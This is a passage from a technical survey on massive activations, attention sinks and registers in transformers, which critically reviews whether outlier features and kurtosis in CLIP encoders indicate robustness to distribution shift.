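If massive activations serve only to provide this constant, supplying it directly should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an additional learned key and value in every attention head, and the massive activations disappeared. The model reached the same perplexity as an ordinary GPT-2 (3.04). Three other ways of adding a bias and a learned sink token placed before the text all failed to remove the massive activations. The experiment used a small model, but a 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, lists other interventions whose results also suggest that sinks act as biases.

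### Where massive activations arise

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed massive activations through the Llama and Qwen models to explain how a value can grow so large within one or two layers. They are a different team from the one that named massive activations. They count each attention step and each feed-forward step (a small network that processes tokens separately) as one block, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4 writes the massive activations into the token's vector, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

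They survive in between because of an arrangement called pre-norm, which nearly all current language models use:

new vector = old vector + block(normalised old vector)

The normalisation applies only to the copy of the vector that the block takes as input. Nothing limits the size of the vector itself, and the middle blocks change the affected coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

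In the block that creates them, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output in an affected coordinate is approximately

λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised vector of the token, s a fixed direction and λ a very large number. For most tokens the component along s is negligible. Because of the square, doubling the component makes the output four times as large, so a token whose vector points along s gets an enormous value. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which is why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

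The first token ends up near s because in a language model it can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same fixed matrix to it in every text. When the researchers put each item of a model's vocabulary first in a text, between 98.4% and 99.9% developed massive activations, but the same items rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the jump to one layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. The feed-forward step in that layer does most of the amplifying, and the learned weights of the normalisation before it regulate the scale. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to a single channel.

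Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and varied the normalisation. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are in a model.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
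| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All four models predict text about equally well and all have attention sinks, but only the standard one has very large activations. Pre-norm makes it easy for training to produce sinks through massive activations, but training produces them in other ways when that is prevented. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* describes an intervention that restores sinks after massive activations have completely disappeared. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026).

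These experiments suggest that the size of an outlier is not very informative. The largest activation ranged from about 1,400 to 12,000 across different learning rates, weight decay settings and amounts of training data, with little relation to perplexity. The run that reached 12,000 was slightly worse than the standard one.

### Which vision transformers have them

Every token in a vision transformer can attend to every other, so no token has the special position of a text's first word. Vision transformers differ much more than language models in whether they have outliers and in how they are trained. DeiT3 is a recipe for training vision transformers on class labels. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. DINO and its successor DINOv2 train a network, without labels or captions, to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. A masked autoencoder learns by filling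 in hidden parts of images.

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2. Each image had fewer than four, always in the same coordinates but in patches that changed from image to image. In CLIP's ViT-L they appear at layer 13 of 24. As in the language models, setting the two largest to zero at that layer considerably lowered accuracy, here measured as zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference, so they act as biases in this model too.

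The same paper found no massive activations in DINOv2's ViT-S, nor in masked autoencoders of size B and L. But in the ViT-L masked autoencoder, coordinate 927 was uniformly large across tokens. That makes it an outlier feature in the sense of Dettmers and colleagues, so a model can have outlier features without massive activations. Where massive activations appear also varies. In DINOv2's ViT-L, they are gone by the output of the final layer. In a small vision transformer that *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines, they are on the classification token instead of the patches.

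Image generators have outlier features too. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations in every layer of diffusion transformers, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. The size of these activations depends mainly on the current step and hardly at all on the text prompt.

High-norm tokens attracted researchers' interest because they spoil attention maps. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined the largest DINOv2 model, in which most patch tokens had a norm below 100 and 2.4% had one above 150. The high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them, and the original DINO had none.

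Model size does not fully explain which vision models have these outliers. Darcet and colleagues saw artifacts in OpenCLIP and DeiT3 already at size B. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on more models in 2026 and found that OpenCLIP's ViT-B had longer outlier vectors than the much larger ViT-H. They confirmed that DINO, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B have none. They also list the small DeiT3-S among the models with outliers, but its vector lengths form one broad distribution with a long tail, from about 200 to 1,400, rather than the two clearly separate groups seen in OpenCLIP's ViT-B.

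DeiT3 matters here because it learns from labels alone. If high-norm tokens appear in a model trained only on standard ImageNet, they can't depend on training with huge collections of captioned images. However, not all the DeiT3 models studied were clearly trained that way. Darcet and colleagues retrained theirs on ImageNet-22k, a larger labelled collection. Baxevanakis and colleagues used published checkpoints and list the standard ImageNet-1K as DeiT3's training set, but their introduction mentions ImageNet-22K in connection with DeiT3.

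Their other supervised models support the same conclusion. PVTv2 and Swin v2, transformers that process an image in stages of decreasing resolution, also have high-norm tokens, and the paper lists ImageNet-1K as the training set for both. In every size of PVTv2 except the smallest, the vector lengths fall into two groups. High-norm patch tokens therefore seem to occur in ordinary supervised models, and finding them is weak evidence of robustness. This does not contradict Crabbé and colleagues, who examined the vector passed to the classification head, not individual patches.

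### What the high-norm tokens hold

High-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform background, on patches that closely resemble their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual DINOv2 tokens to test what information they contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position correctly from 42% of ordinary tokens and 23% of high-norm tokens. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17% from one ordinary token, 79% from one high-norm token and 87% from the classification token. On ImageNet, high-norm tokens were only three points more accurate than ordinary ones (69% against 66%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

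The positions of these tokens are unstable, as one might expect if their content matters little. *Beyond Semantics* compared two crops of the same picture, shifted by a single patch. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the classification token's attention to the outlier tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches between the crops, while its attention to the other tokens moved by 2.5. Other tokens also seem able to replace the outliers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when researchers hide the tokens with massive activations, a few others take on the extreme values and the attention.

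Researchers still disagree about whether the tokens store information about the image or only hold a constant. Sun and colleagues favour the constant, because replacing the massive activations with their mean doesn't hurt the network's performance. But both can be true, since a token with 1,024 coordinates can have two that are huge and fixed and hundreds that vary with the image. A linear classifier can extract information from the varying coordinates even if the network makes little use of them.

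### Registers

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network dedicated storage by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input sequence and discarding them at the output. They trained DeiT3, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models with and without registers. With registers, no patch token had an extreme norm, and ImageNet accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. An algorithm for finding objects without labels, which relies on smooth feature maps, improved from 35% to 55% correct with DINOv2 on one dataset, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

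Adding registers moves the outliers but doesn't remove them. In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in register 3. They then replaced all the registers at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, which removes any information the registers held about a particular image. ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original for all four model sizes, so registers work as constants, at least for ordinary ImageNet classification.

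Training a large model again just to add registers is expensive. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* avoids this by finding the source of the outliers. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 they appear after the feed-forward step of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons (coordinates inside that small network) are consistently very active at outlier positions. The method has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark the patch tokens with a norm above 75.
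2. Average each neuron's activation at the marked positions, and keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.
3. Add one extra token, made of zeros, to the input.
4. For each of the ten neurons, copy its highest activation to the extra token and set it to zero at all other tokens.

The outliers then form in the extra token instead of the patches, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stays at 71.3% for ViT-B/16. Setting the neurons to zero without providing another token for the outliers lowers accuracy by about 20%, so accuracy depends on the outliers being present but not on which token holds them.

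Moving outliers can also mask part of an image. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone writes another object's name on it, and this attack succeeded 50.5% of the time on OpenAI's CLIP. Moving the outliers onto the patches that contain the writing reduced that to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%). This result provides little evidence about whether outliers are a sign of robustness, because the researchers located the text beforehand and deliberately placed the outliers over it.

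### Accuracy on shifted images with and without registers

Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, measured how registers affect accuracy under natural distribution shift. They trained a linear head on ImageNet using frozen DINOv2 encoders, which had been trained with and without registers. The head received the classification token together with the average of the patch tokens.

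| DINOv2 encoder | Registers | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | No | 84.5% | 55.5% | 63.9% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | Yes | 84.2% | 54.6% | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| ViT-L | No | 86.3% | 71.2% | 74.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT-L | Yes | 86.7% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 61.9% |
| ViT-g | No | 86.5% | 73.4% | 77.6% | 61.2% |
| ViT-g | Yes | 87.1% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 62.9% |

Registers add an average of 0.9 points for ViT-B, 2.2 for ViT-L and 1.7 for ViT-g across the three shifted sets. The two larger models also improved slightly on ImageNet. On the trend line for ordinary models, ImageNet gains of that size correspond to less than one point on shifted data, so there may be a small improvement in effective robustness.

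The removal of high-norm patches probably doesn't explain this, since ViT-B had none without registers and still gained accuracy on two of the three sets. The encoders with registers also come from separate training runs, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* points out that differences in initialisation could explain small changes in accuracy. The safest reading is that clean patch tokens do not reduce DINOv2's accuracy on shifted images. This doesn't show that a model can be robust without outliers, because the registers contain them.

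Yellapragada and colleagues obtained larger gains by giving the head the average of the registers instead of the average of the patches. Accuracy on the shifted sets rose by a further 2 to 3 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. This suggests that the registers hold some image information that matters more for unfamiliar pictures than for ordinary ones, which the averaging test on ImageNet would have missed. But part of the gain could come from removing the patch average. A head trained on the registers alone did worse on shifted data.

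### Presence and absence by model family

The table lists the findings by kind of outlier, since a "no" for one kind says nothing about the others.

| Model family | Kind of outlier | Present? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type language models | Outlier dimensions | Yes | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B and 13B | Outlier features | Yes, 10 and 25 coordinates | Sun and colleagues |
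| LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon, MPT, Phi-2, GPT-2 | Massive activations | Yes, at the first token and in some models at punctuation and minor words | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-2 with a learned key and value per attention head | Massive activations | No | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama-style model with extra normalisation | Massive activations | Much smaller or absent | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L | Massive activations | Yes, in patches that vary by image | Sun and colleagues |
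| OpenCLIP ViT-B and larger | High-norm tokens | Yes | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINO | High-norm tokens | No | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-S and ViT-B | High-norm tokens | No | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Massive activations | Yes in late layers, but not in the final output | Sun and colleagues |
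| DINOv2 ViT-g | High-norm tokens | Yes | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-g with registers | Massive activations | Yes, but only in one register | Sun and colleagues |
| DeiT3 ViT-B (ImageNet-22k) | High-norm tokens | Yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| DeiT3 ViT-S (probably ImageNet-1K) | High-norm tokens | Long tail, no separate group | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| PVTv2 except the smallest; Swin v2 (ImageNet-1K) | High-norm tokens | Yes | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
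| Masked autoencoders ViT-B and ViT-L | Massive activations | No, but ViT-L has one coordinate that is large at every token | Sun and colleagues |
| Diffusion transformers | Massive activations | Yes, in all layers | *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* |

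## What did the comparison of robust and non-robust CLIP models find?

The models surveyed so far differ in architecture, size, training method and training data, so knowing which ones have outliers is weak evidence about robustness. Crabbé and colleagues compared models that shared an architecture. For each of several encoder designs, they gathered models with very different robustness and computed the same statistic on all of them. They released a first version of the paper in October 2023 and published a revised one, with more models and weaker claims, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

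### The 39 models

Each encoder has one of five backbones: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, or the vision transformers ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The models fall into four groups.

| Group | Models | Training | Robustness to the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 16 | Image-caption pairs from one of six large datasets | Highest |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 16 | The same encoders, trained further on labelled ImageNet images | Lower, but still above the line for ordinary models |
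| Supervised | 4 | ImageNet labels only, from scratch | Almost none |
| ImageNet-Captions | 3 | ImageNet images with their original web text | None |

The six datasets are OpenAI's unreleased collection, YFCC-15M and CC-12M (about 15 and 12 million captioned images), LAION-400M and LAION-2B (about 400 million and 2 billion), and DataComp. Crabbé and colleagues used every combination of backbone and dataset available in the OpenCLIP repository, but many don't exist. In the first version of the paper, the ResNets were trained on OpenAI's data or one of the two small datasets, and the vision transformers on OpenAI's data or one of the large web collections. A difference between a ResNet and a vision transformer may therefore be due to their training data.

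They made the fine-tuned models by training each zero-shot model for ten passes over the ImageNet training set at a low learning rate. For the supervised vision transformers they used published weights. They trained the supervised ResNets themselves, for 90 passes, because no public ImageNet weights exist for CLIP's variant of the ResNet. Among other small differences, this variant ends with an attention step instead of the standard averaging over image positions. The ViT-L/14 has no supervised counterpart because training it from scratch on ImageNet did not converge.

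Supervised models are an imperfect comparison group for CLIP. Fang, Wortsman and colleagues note in their slides for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* (2022) that CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet model in its loss function, its use of language, the size of its training set and the source of its images. If outlier features appeared in CLIP but not in supervised models, any of these differences could be the reason.

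ImageNet-Captions removes several of them. Fang and colleagues took ImageNet photographs that were still on Flickr and recovered the text their owners had posted with them. A CLIP model trained on these pairs still learns to match images with text and classifies through captions, but its images come from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues found that such models lack CLIP's robustness. They gave Crabbé and colleagues three of these models, one trained on the photographs' titles alone, one on titles and descriptions, and one on titles, descriptions and tags.

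All three are ResNet-50s, so the vision transformers are compared only with supervised non-robust models. There are seven non-robust models in total, four of them ResNet-50s, and all seven were trained only on ImageNet photographs.

Crabbé and colleagues measured robustness only relative to ImageNet, because the robust and non-robust groups clearly differ there. They note that when a 2023 study by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues added YFCC-15M as a reference, no model, CLIP included, was much more robust than the others. Their result is therefore about robustness to shifts away from ImageNet.

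### Why they looked only at the last layer

Crabbé and colleagues examined only the last layer, partly because its output is the classification head's only input. They also based this choice on a layer-by-layer comparison of zero-shot and fine-tuned models, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

CKA measures how closely two layers agree about which images are similar. To compute it, one runs the same batch of images through both networks and measures, within each layer, how similar the activation vectors are for each pair of images. CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same in both layers, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Rotating the axes of one layer does not change CKA, so a rotation alone cannot explain a low value.

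Crabbé and colleagues measured the similarity between the zero-shot and fine-tuned encoders on ordinary ImageNet images and on the shifted sets. Similarity often fell sharply in the last layer. Since fine-tuning also typically removes about half of the effective robustness, they considered the last layer the most promising place to look for what had changed.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. It shows where fine-tuning changes the model most, but some of that change must come from adapting to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is unrelated to losing robustness. It also doesn't rule out outliers in earlier layers, such as the massive activations that disappear before the output in DINOv2's ViT-L.

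The kurtosis measurement itself needed only the ordinary ImageNet test images.

### Kurtosis separates zero-shot CLIP from everything else

The table combines two results from the first version, in which Crabbé and colleagues studied 12 of the 16 zero-shot models. "ER" stands for effective robustness, measured in percentage points.

| Backbone | Training data | Kurtosis, zero-shot | Kurtosis, fine-tuned | ER, zero-shot | ER, fine-tuned |
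|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 73.6 | 4.6 | 21 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 8.0 | 3.9 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 8.2 | 4.0 | 14 | 7 |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 32.1 | 3.4 | 24 | 11 |
| ResNet-101 | YFCC-15M | 7.3 | 3.5 | 9 | 3 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 81.0 | 3.4 | 31 | 14 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 10.9 | 3.4 | 24 | 13 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 26 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 24.3 | 3.1 | 27 | 15 |
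| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 74.6 | 3.1 | 24 | 10 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 19.5 | 3.1 | 24 | 13 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 12.1 | 3.2 | 27 | 12 |

(The 14 points for the fine-tuned OpenAI ViT-B/16 are one less than the earlier calculation gave, presumably because that one started from rounded accuracies.)

The supervised models have a kurtosis of 2.9 for both ResNets, 4.2 for ViT-B/16 and 3.9 for ViT-B/32, and their effective robustness is at most 2 points. Every zero-shot model in the table has a kurtosis between 7.3 and 81.0, while every fine-tuned or supervised model has one between 2.9 and 4.6.

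The size of the gap varies a lot, though. The kurtosis of 74.6 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 corresponds to one coordinate about 18 times as large as the typical spread of the others. With the same 512 coordinates, a kurtosis of 7.3 needs only one coordinate about 7.4 times as large as the spread, and a kurtosis of 4.6 needs one about 5.8 times as large. At the lower end, then, whether a model has outlier features is a matter of degree. The models trained on OpenAI's data have the strongest outliers, with the highest kurtosis for each of the four backbones.

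The ImageNet-Captions models, which Crabbé and colleagues added in the second version, have a kurtosis of about 3 and no outlier features. This is probably the most informative result in the comparison, because these models were also trained on captions with CLIP's objective. The training method alone is therefore not enough to produce outlier features.

Outlier features also appeared in CLIP's ResNets, although researchers had previously reported them only in language models and transformers. The explanations for massive activations rely on attention and on how transformer blocks add up their outputs, so they don't obviously apply to a convolutional network. CLIP's ResNets do end with an attention-pooling step, but the supervised ResNets have the same step and a kurtosis of 2.9. Attention pooling may therefore help outlier features form, but it doesn't create them without the right training.

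Fine-tuning brought kurtosis close to 3 in every case, from as high as 81.0. The fine-tuned models still had between 1 and 15 points of effective robustness, and 10 of the 12 had at least 7. In the first version of their paper, Crabbé and colleagues acknowledged that kurtosis cannot be used to distinguish a fine-tuned model from a supervised one, even though the fine-tuned model is clearly more robust.

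They also tested whether the pattern depends on CLIP's exact objective. CoCa (Contrastive Captioner) trains an image encoder on CLIP's matching task while also training a text decoder to write the caption. Two zero-shot CoCa encoders had a kurtosis of 12.0 and 15.5, which fell to 3.6 and 4.6 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Adding the captioning task therefore doesn't remove outlier features, and fine-tuning again lowers kurtosis. This is a limited test because CoCa is closely related to CLIP.

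### Blending the weights of two models

Comparing separate models gives only a few levels of robustness per backbone. To get a continuous range, Crabbé and colleagues used WiSE-FT, a technique Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022 for fine-tuning models without losing robustness. It takes a zero-shot model with weights θ₀ and its fine-tuned version with weights θ₁ and mixes them, weight by weight:

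θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

The blend is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. If a weight is 0.8 in the zero-shot model and 0.4 in the fine-tuned one, the blend uses 0.7 at α = 0.25. These averages of two neural networks work surprisingly well here, probably because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one and its weights changed little.

For the models trained on OpenAI and LAION data, effective robustness and kurtosis both declined gradually as α rose. For those trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, effective robustness rose until α = 0.4 and then fell, and kurtosis began to drop substantially after the same point. Crabbé and colleagues concluded that kurtosis is a good proxy for how a model's effective robustness changes.

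The gradual declines are not strong evidence for this. The ends of each path were already known to differ in both respects, and almost any quantity that changes smoothly between them would appear to follow effective robustness. The YFCC-15M and CC-12M models are a slightly better test, because their robustness doesn't change steadily from one end to the other, and the two declines still begin at about the same place.

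Kurtosis goes with effective robustness in these experiments, but the blend with the highest kurtosis may not be the most accurate. With OpenAI and LAION data, blends often had higher accuracy on the shifted images than either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model, yet the pure zero-shot model had the highest kurtosis. With the two smaller datasets, accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images rose all the way to the fully fine-tuned model, where kurtosis is near 3.

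### Privileged directions

A large coordinate matters only if the classification head uses it, so Crabbé and colleagues looked for directions that are important to both parts of the classifier.

They started with the head's weight matrix W, which has one row per class. A singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple steps:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each step takes the component of the activation vector along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a strength σᵢ (the singular value) and distributes the result over the classes in a fixed pattern uᵢ. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ all have length 1, so σᵢ alone measures how much the head amplifies the direction. It doesn't depend on whether the encoder ever produces activations along that direction, which is why they added a second factor:

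importance of direction i = (σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ) × average over images of |cos(vᵢ, h)|

The cosine is close to 1 or −1 when the activation vector h points along vᵢ and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Suppose a head has only three directions, with singular values 6, 3 and 1 and average absolute cosines 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The importances are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, with an average of 0.22. In the second version, a model's score is the largest importance divided by the average, here about 2.5. A model has a privileged direction when this ratio is unusually high.

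All the robust zero-shot models had a privileged direction. Fine-tuned models also had privileged directions, but generally weaker ones. The exceptions in the paper's first version were the ResNets trained on YFCC-15M, whose privileged direction became stronger with fine-tuning. Crabbé and colleagues suspected this was because those models were so inaccurate before fine-tuning (32% and 34% on ImageNet).

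At first, a privileged direction looked like a better sign of robustness than kurtosis. The supervised models in the first version had none, the fine-tuned ones had a weak one and the zero-shot ones a strong one, which matches the order of their robustness. Crabbé and colleagues also examined NoCLIP, a ViT-B/16 trained on the YFCC-15M photographs without their captions and then on a subset that could be matched to ImageNet classes. It had 4 points of effective robustness, but its kurtosis was only 3.4, which means it had no outlier features in the usual sense. It still had a privileged direction, and they took this as a sign that the pattern extends to models trained without language.

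The wider comparison in 2024 did not support this. Crabbé and colleagues found privileged directions in some of the non-robust models too, and stopped treating them as an indicator of robustness.

Another reason to be careful with the importance score is that it measures the size of a direction's contribution to the class scores, and a large contribution doesn't necessarily help the model choose between classes. In a zero-shot model, the rows of W are caption vectors, and CLIP's caption vectors share a large common offset. For example, a three-class head could have the rows (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1). Its largest singular value, about 17, belongs to the first axis, and the other two are below 2. If the encoder also gives large values to the first coordinate, the first axis has by far the highest importance. Yet it adds the same amount to all three class scores, so it can't affect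 which class wins. Real CLIP heads are less extreme, but part of their privileged direction could be such an offset.

### What the strongest directions respond to

Crabbé and colleagues next asked what information the privileged directions carry. They used Broden, a dataset that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 for this kind of analysis. It contains 63,305 images annotated with 1,197 concepts, including scenes (street), objects (flower), parts of objects (headboard), textures (swirly), colours and materials.

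The procedure for one concept and one direction is as follows:

1. Take the images that contain the concept and an equal number that don't.
2. Compute each image's activation vector and its component along the direction.
3. Rank the images by that component.
4. Compute the average precision of the ranking, which is 1 if every image with the concept comes before every image without it, and around 0.5 if the order is random.

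If the average precision is at least 0.9, they count the direction as encoding the concept. They report that their conclusions stay the same with a threshold of 0.85.

In OpenAI's two zero-shot ViT-B models, the most privileged direction encoded the same top three concepts: meshed, flecked and perforated. In the ResNet-50 it encoded knitted and chequered. In the ResNet-101 the top concepts were moon bounce (an inflatable castle), inflatable bounce game and ball pit, which have strongly contrasting colours but are not textures. Crabbé and colleagues describe these concepts as regular alternating patterns, made by holes or changes of colour. They compare these patterns to the outliers in language models, which concentrate on separators such as the end of a sentence.

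Fine-tuning replaced these concepts with particular places: a martial arts gym for the ViT-B/16, a tennis court for the ViT-B/32, a mountain pass for the ResNet-50 and a flight of stairs for the ResNet-101. This makes some sense, since training on 1,000 object classes favours recognising specific contents.

In most of the other zero-shot models, the most privileged direction also encodes textures, such as scaly, stained, matted and polka dotted. But in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, the top concepts were temple, courtyard and cabana. In the ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp, the top concept was jail cell, with an average precision of 0.84. This is below the 0.9 threshold, so the direction encoded no concept. These two models have 24 and 27 points of effective robustness, so a model can be robust without encoding textures in its most privileged direction.

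These results also suggest that outlier features are not just constants. An average precision above 0.9 for "meshed" means that the component along the strongest direction differs systematically between images with and without a mesh. Average precision depends only on how the component ranks the images, so adding the same number to every image's component would not change it. Even if much of that component is a fixed offset, the rest carries information about the image.

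### Counting concepts

The same procedure gives a count of all the concepts an encoder represents. For each model, Crabbé and colleagues counted how many of the 1,197 concepts reached an average precision of 0.9 in at least one of the head's directions. The numbers for the OpenAI encoders and the supervised models are:

| Backbone | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 507 | 311 | 418 |
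| ResNet-101 | 489 | 323 | 397 |
| ViT-B/16 | 702 | 555 | 635 |
| ViT-B/32 | 689 | 557 | 559 |

The 12 zero-shot models in the first version each had between 489 and 733 concepts, always more than the fine-tuned version of the same model or the supervised model with the same backbone. For the OpenAI backbones, many concepts appeared in all three kinds of model, from 237 (ResNet-101) to 516 (ViT-B/16), and between 77 (ViT-B/16) and 105 (ResNet-50) appeared only in the zero-shot model. Most of the fine-tuned models' concepts also appeared in the zero-shot models.

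The count depends on which directions one examines, so Crabbé and colleagues repeated it for the OpenAI models using the original coordinates instead of the head's directions. The totals changed (for example, the ResNet-50's fell from 507 to 395), but zero-shot models still had more concepts than fine-tuned ones. The count also depends on the number of directions, because each one is another chance to pass the threshold, so it is safest to compare only models of equal width.

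In 2023 they presented a high number of concepts as a sign of robustness, but the results in their own table already cast doubt on this. Fine-tuned models are more robust than supervised ones, so they should encode more concepts if the claim is right. In 9 of the 12 cases, the fine-tuned model encodes fewer. It encodes more only for the three ResNets trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M.

The ImageNet-Captions models encode many concepts but are not robust, so encoding many concepts does not guarantee robustness. Crabbé and colleagues therefore proposed that concept counts reflect language supervision. Training on captions can lead a model to represent whatever people mention in them, including textures and materials, whereas ImageNet labels name only the main object. This would also explain why the number of concepts drops after fine-tuning, which replaces captions with labels. It remains a hypothesis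 because they didn't vary the amount of language while keeping everything else fixed.

They also averaged the number of concepts per direction to measure how polysemantic the encoders are. A direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The first version reports averages from 3.0 concepts per direction in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16.0 in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, and describes robust models as highly polysemantic. But all seven vision transformers are above 11 and all five ResNets are below 8, so architecture seems to affect polysemanticity more than robustness does. OpenAI's ResNet-50 has three times the effective robustness of the ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M (21 points against 7), but about half as many concepts per direction (3.0 against 6.4).

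### From three signatures to one indicator

The two versions reach noticeably different conclusions from largely the same experiments:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Robust zero-shot models | 12 | 16 |
| Non-robust models | 4 supervised | 4 supervised, 3 ImageNet-Captions |
| Outlier features | All robust models have them | Many or most robust models have them, and no non-robust model does |
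| Privileged directions | A signature of robustness | Not an indicator, because some non-robust models have them |
| Number of concepts | A signature of robustness | Not an indicator, because ImageNet-Captions models also encode many |

Most of the change comes from a better comparison group. In 2023, every non-robust model had learned from labels and every highly robust one from captions, so any side effect of learning from captions would have looked like a sign of robustness. This seems to be what happened with the concept counts. Of the three properties, only outlier features held up with the better comparison group. Crabbé and colleagues also gave less weight to an experiment in which they pruned the less important directions of the head, after finding that supervised models tolerate the same pruning.

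If all robust models had outlier features, a kurtosis near 3 would be a reason to reject a model. Now that the claim covers only "many" or "most" robust models, a high kurtosis still suggests robustness, but a low one doesn't settle whether a model is robust. The fine-tuned models were already evidence for the weaker claim in 2023, because they had kept part of their robustness but not the outliers.

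The text of the 2024 version does not name the robust zero-shot models that lack outlier features. It says only that each of the five backbones has some robust models with them. All 12 zero-shot models in the 2023 table had a kurtosis of at least 7.3, which Crabbé and colleagues then took to indicate outlier features. The exceptions are probably among the four models they added, unless they later became stricter about values of 7 or 8.

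## How reliable is the presence of outlier features as a sign of robustness?

The claim that outlier features indicate robustness can mean that a model with outlier features is robust, that a model without them is not, or that models with higher activation kurtosis are more robust. One of these can be true while the others are false. Similarly, a fever is a good sign of illness, but many ill people have no fever, and a higher temperature doesn't always mean a worse illness.

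The 2023 version of the paper by Crabbé and colleagues gives kurtosis and effective robustness for 28 models: 12 zero-shot CLIP models, their 12 fine-tuned versions and 4 supervised models. These values are enough to check all three claims, and the counts and correlations below are calculated from them. Effective robustness is rounded to whole percentage points, so small differences mean little.

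### Does a model with outlier features have to be robust?

In these data, the presence of outlier features is a mostly reliable sign of robustness. The 12 models with a kurtosis of 7.3 or more all have at least 7 points of effective robustness. None of the seven non-robust models (the four supervised ones and the three ImageNet-Captions models from 2024) has outlier features.

Seven models is not many, though. If 35% of all non-robust models had outlier features, a random sample of seven would still contain none with them about one time in 20. The seven also aren't a random sample, since all of them were trained only on ImageNet. The comparison lacks a non-robust model trained on a large and varied collection of web images, and a single such model with high kurtosis would refute the claim.

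The answer also depends on how much effective robustness a model needs to count as robust:

| Effective robustness required | Models with outlier features that are robust | Robust models that have outlier features | Models without outlier features that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 of 12 | 12 of 22 | 10 of 16 |
| 10 points | 10 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 8 of 16 |
| 20 points | 9 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 16 |

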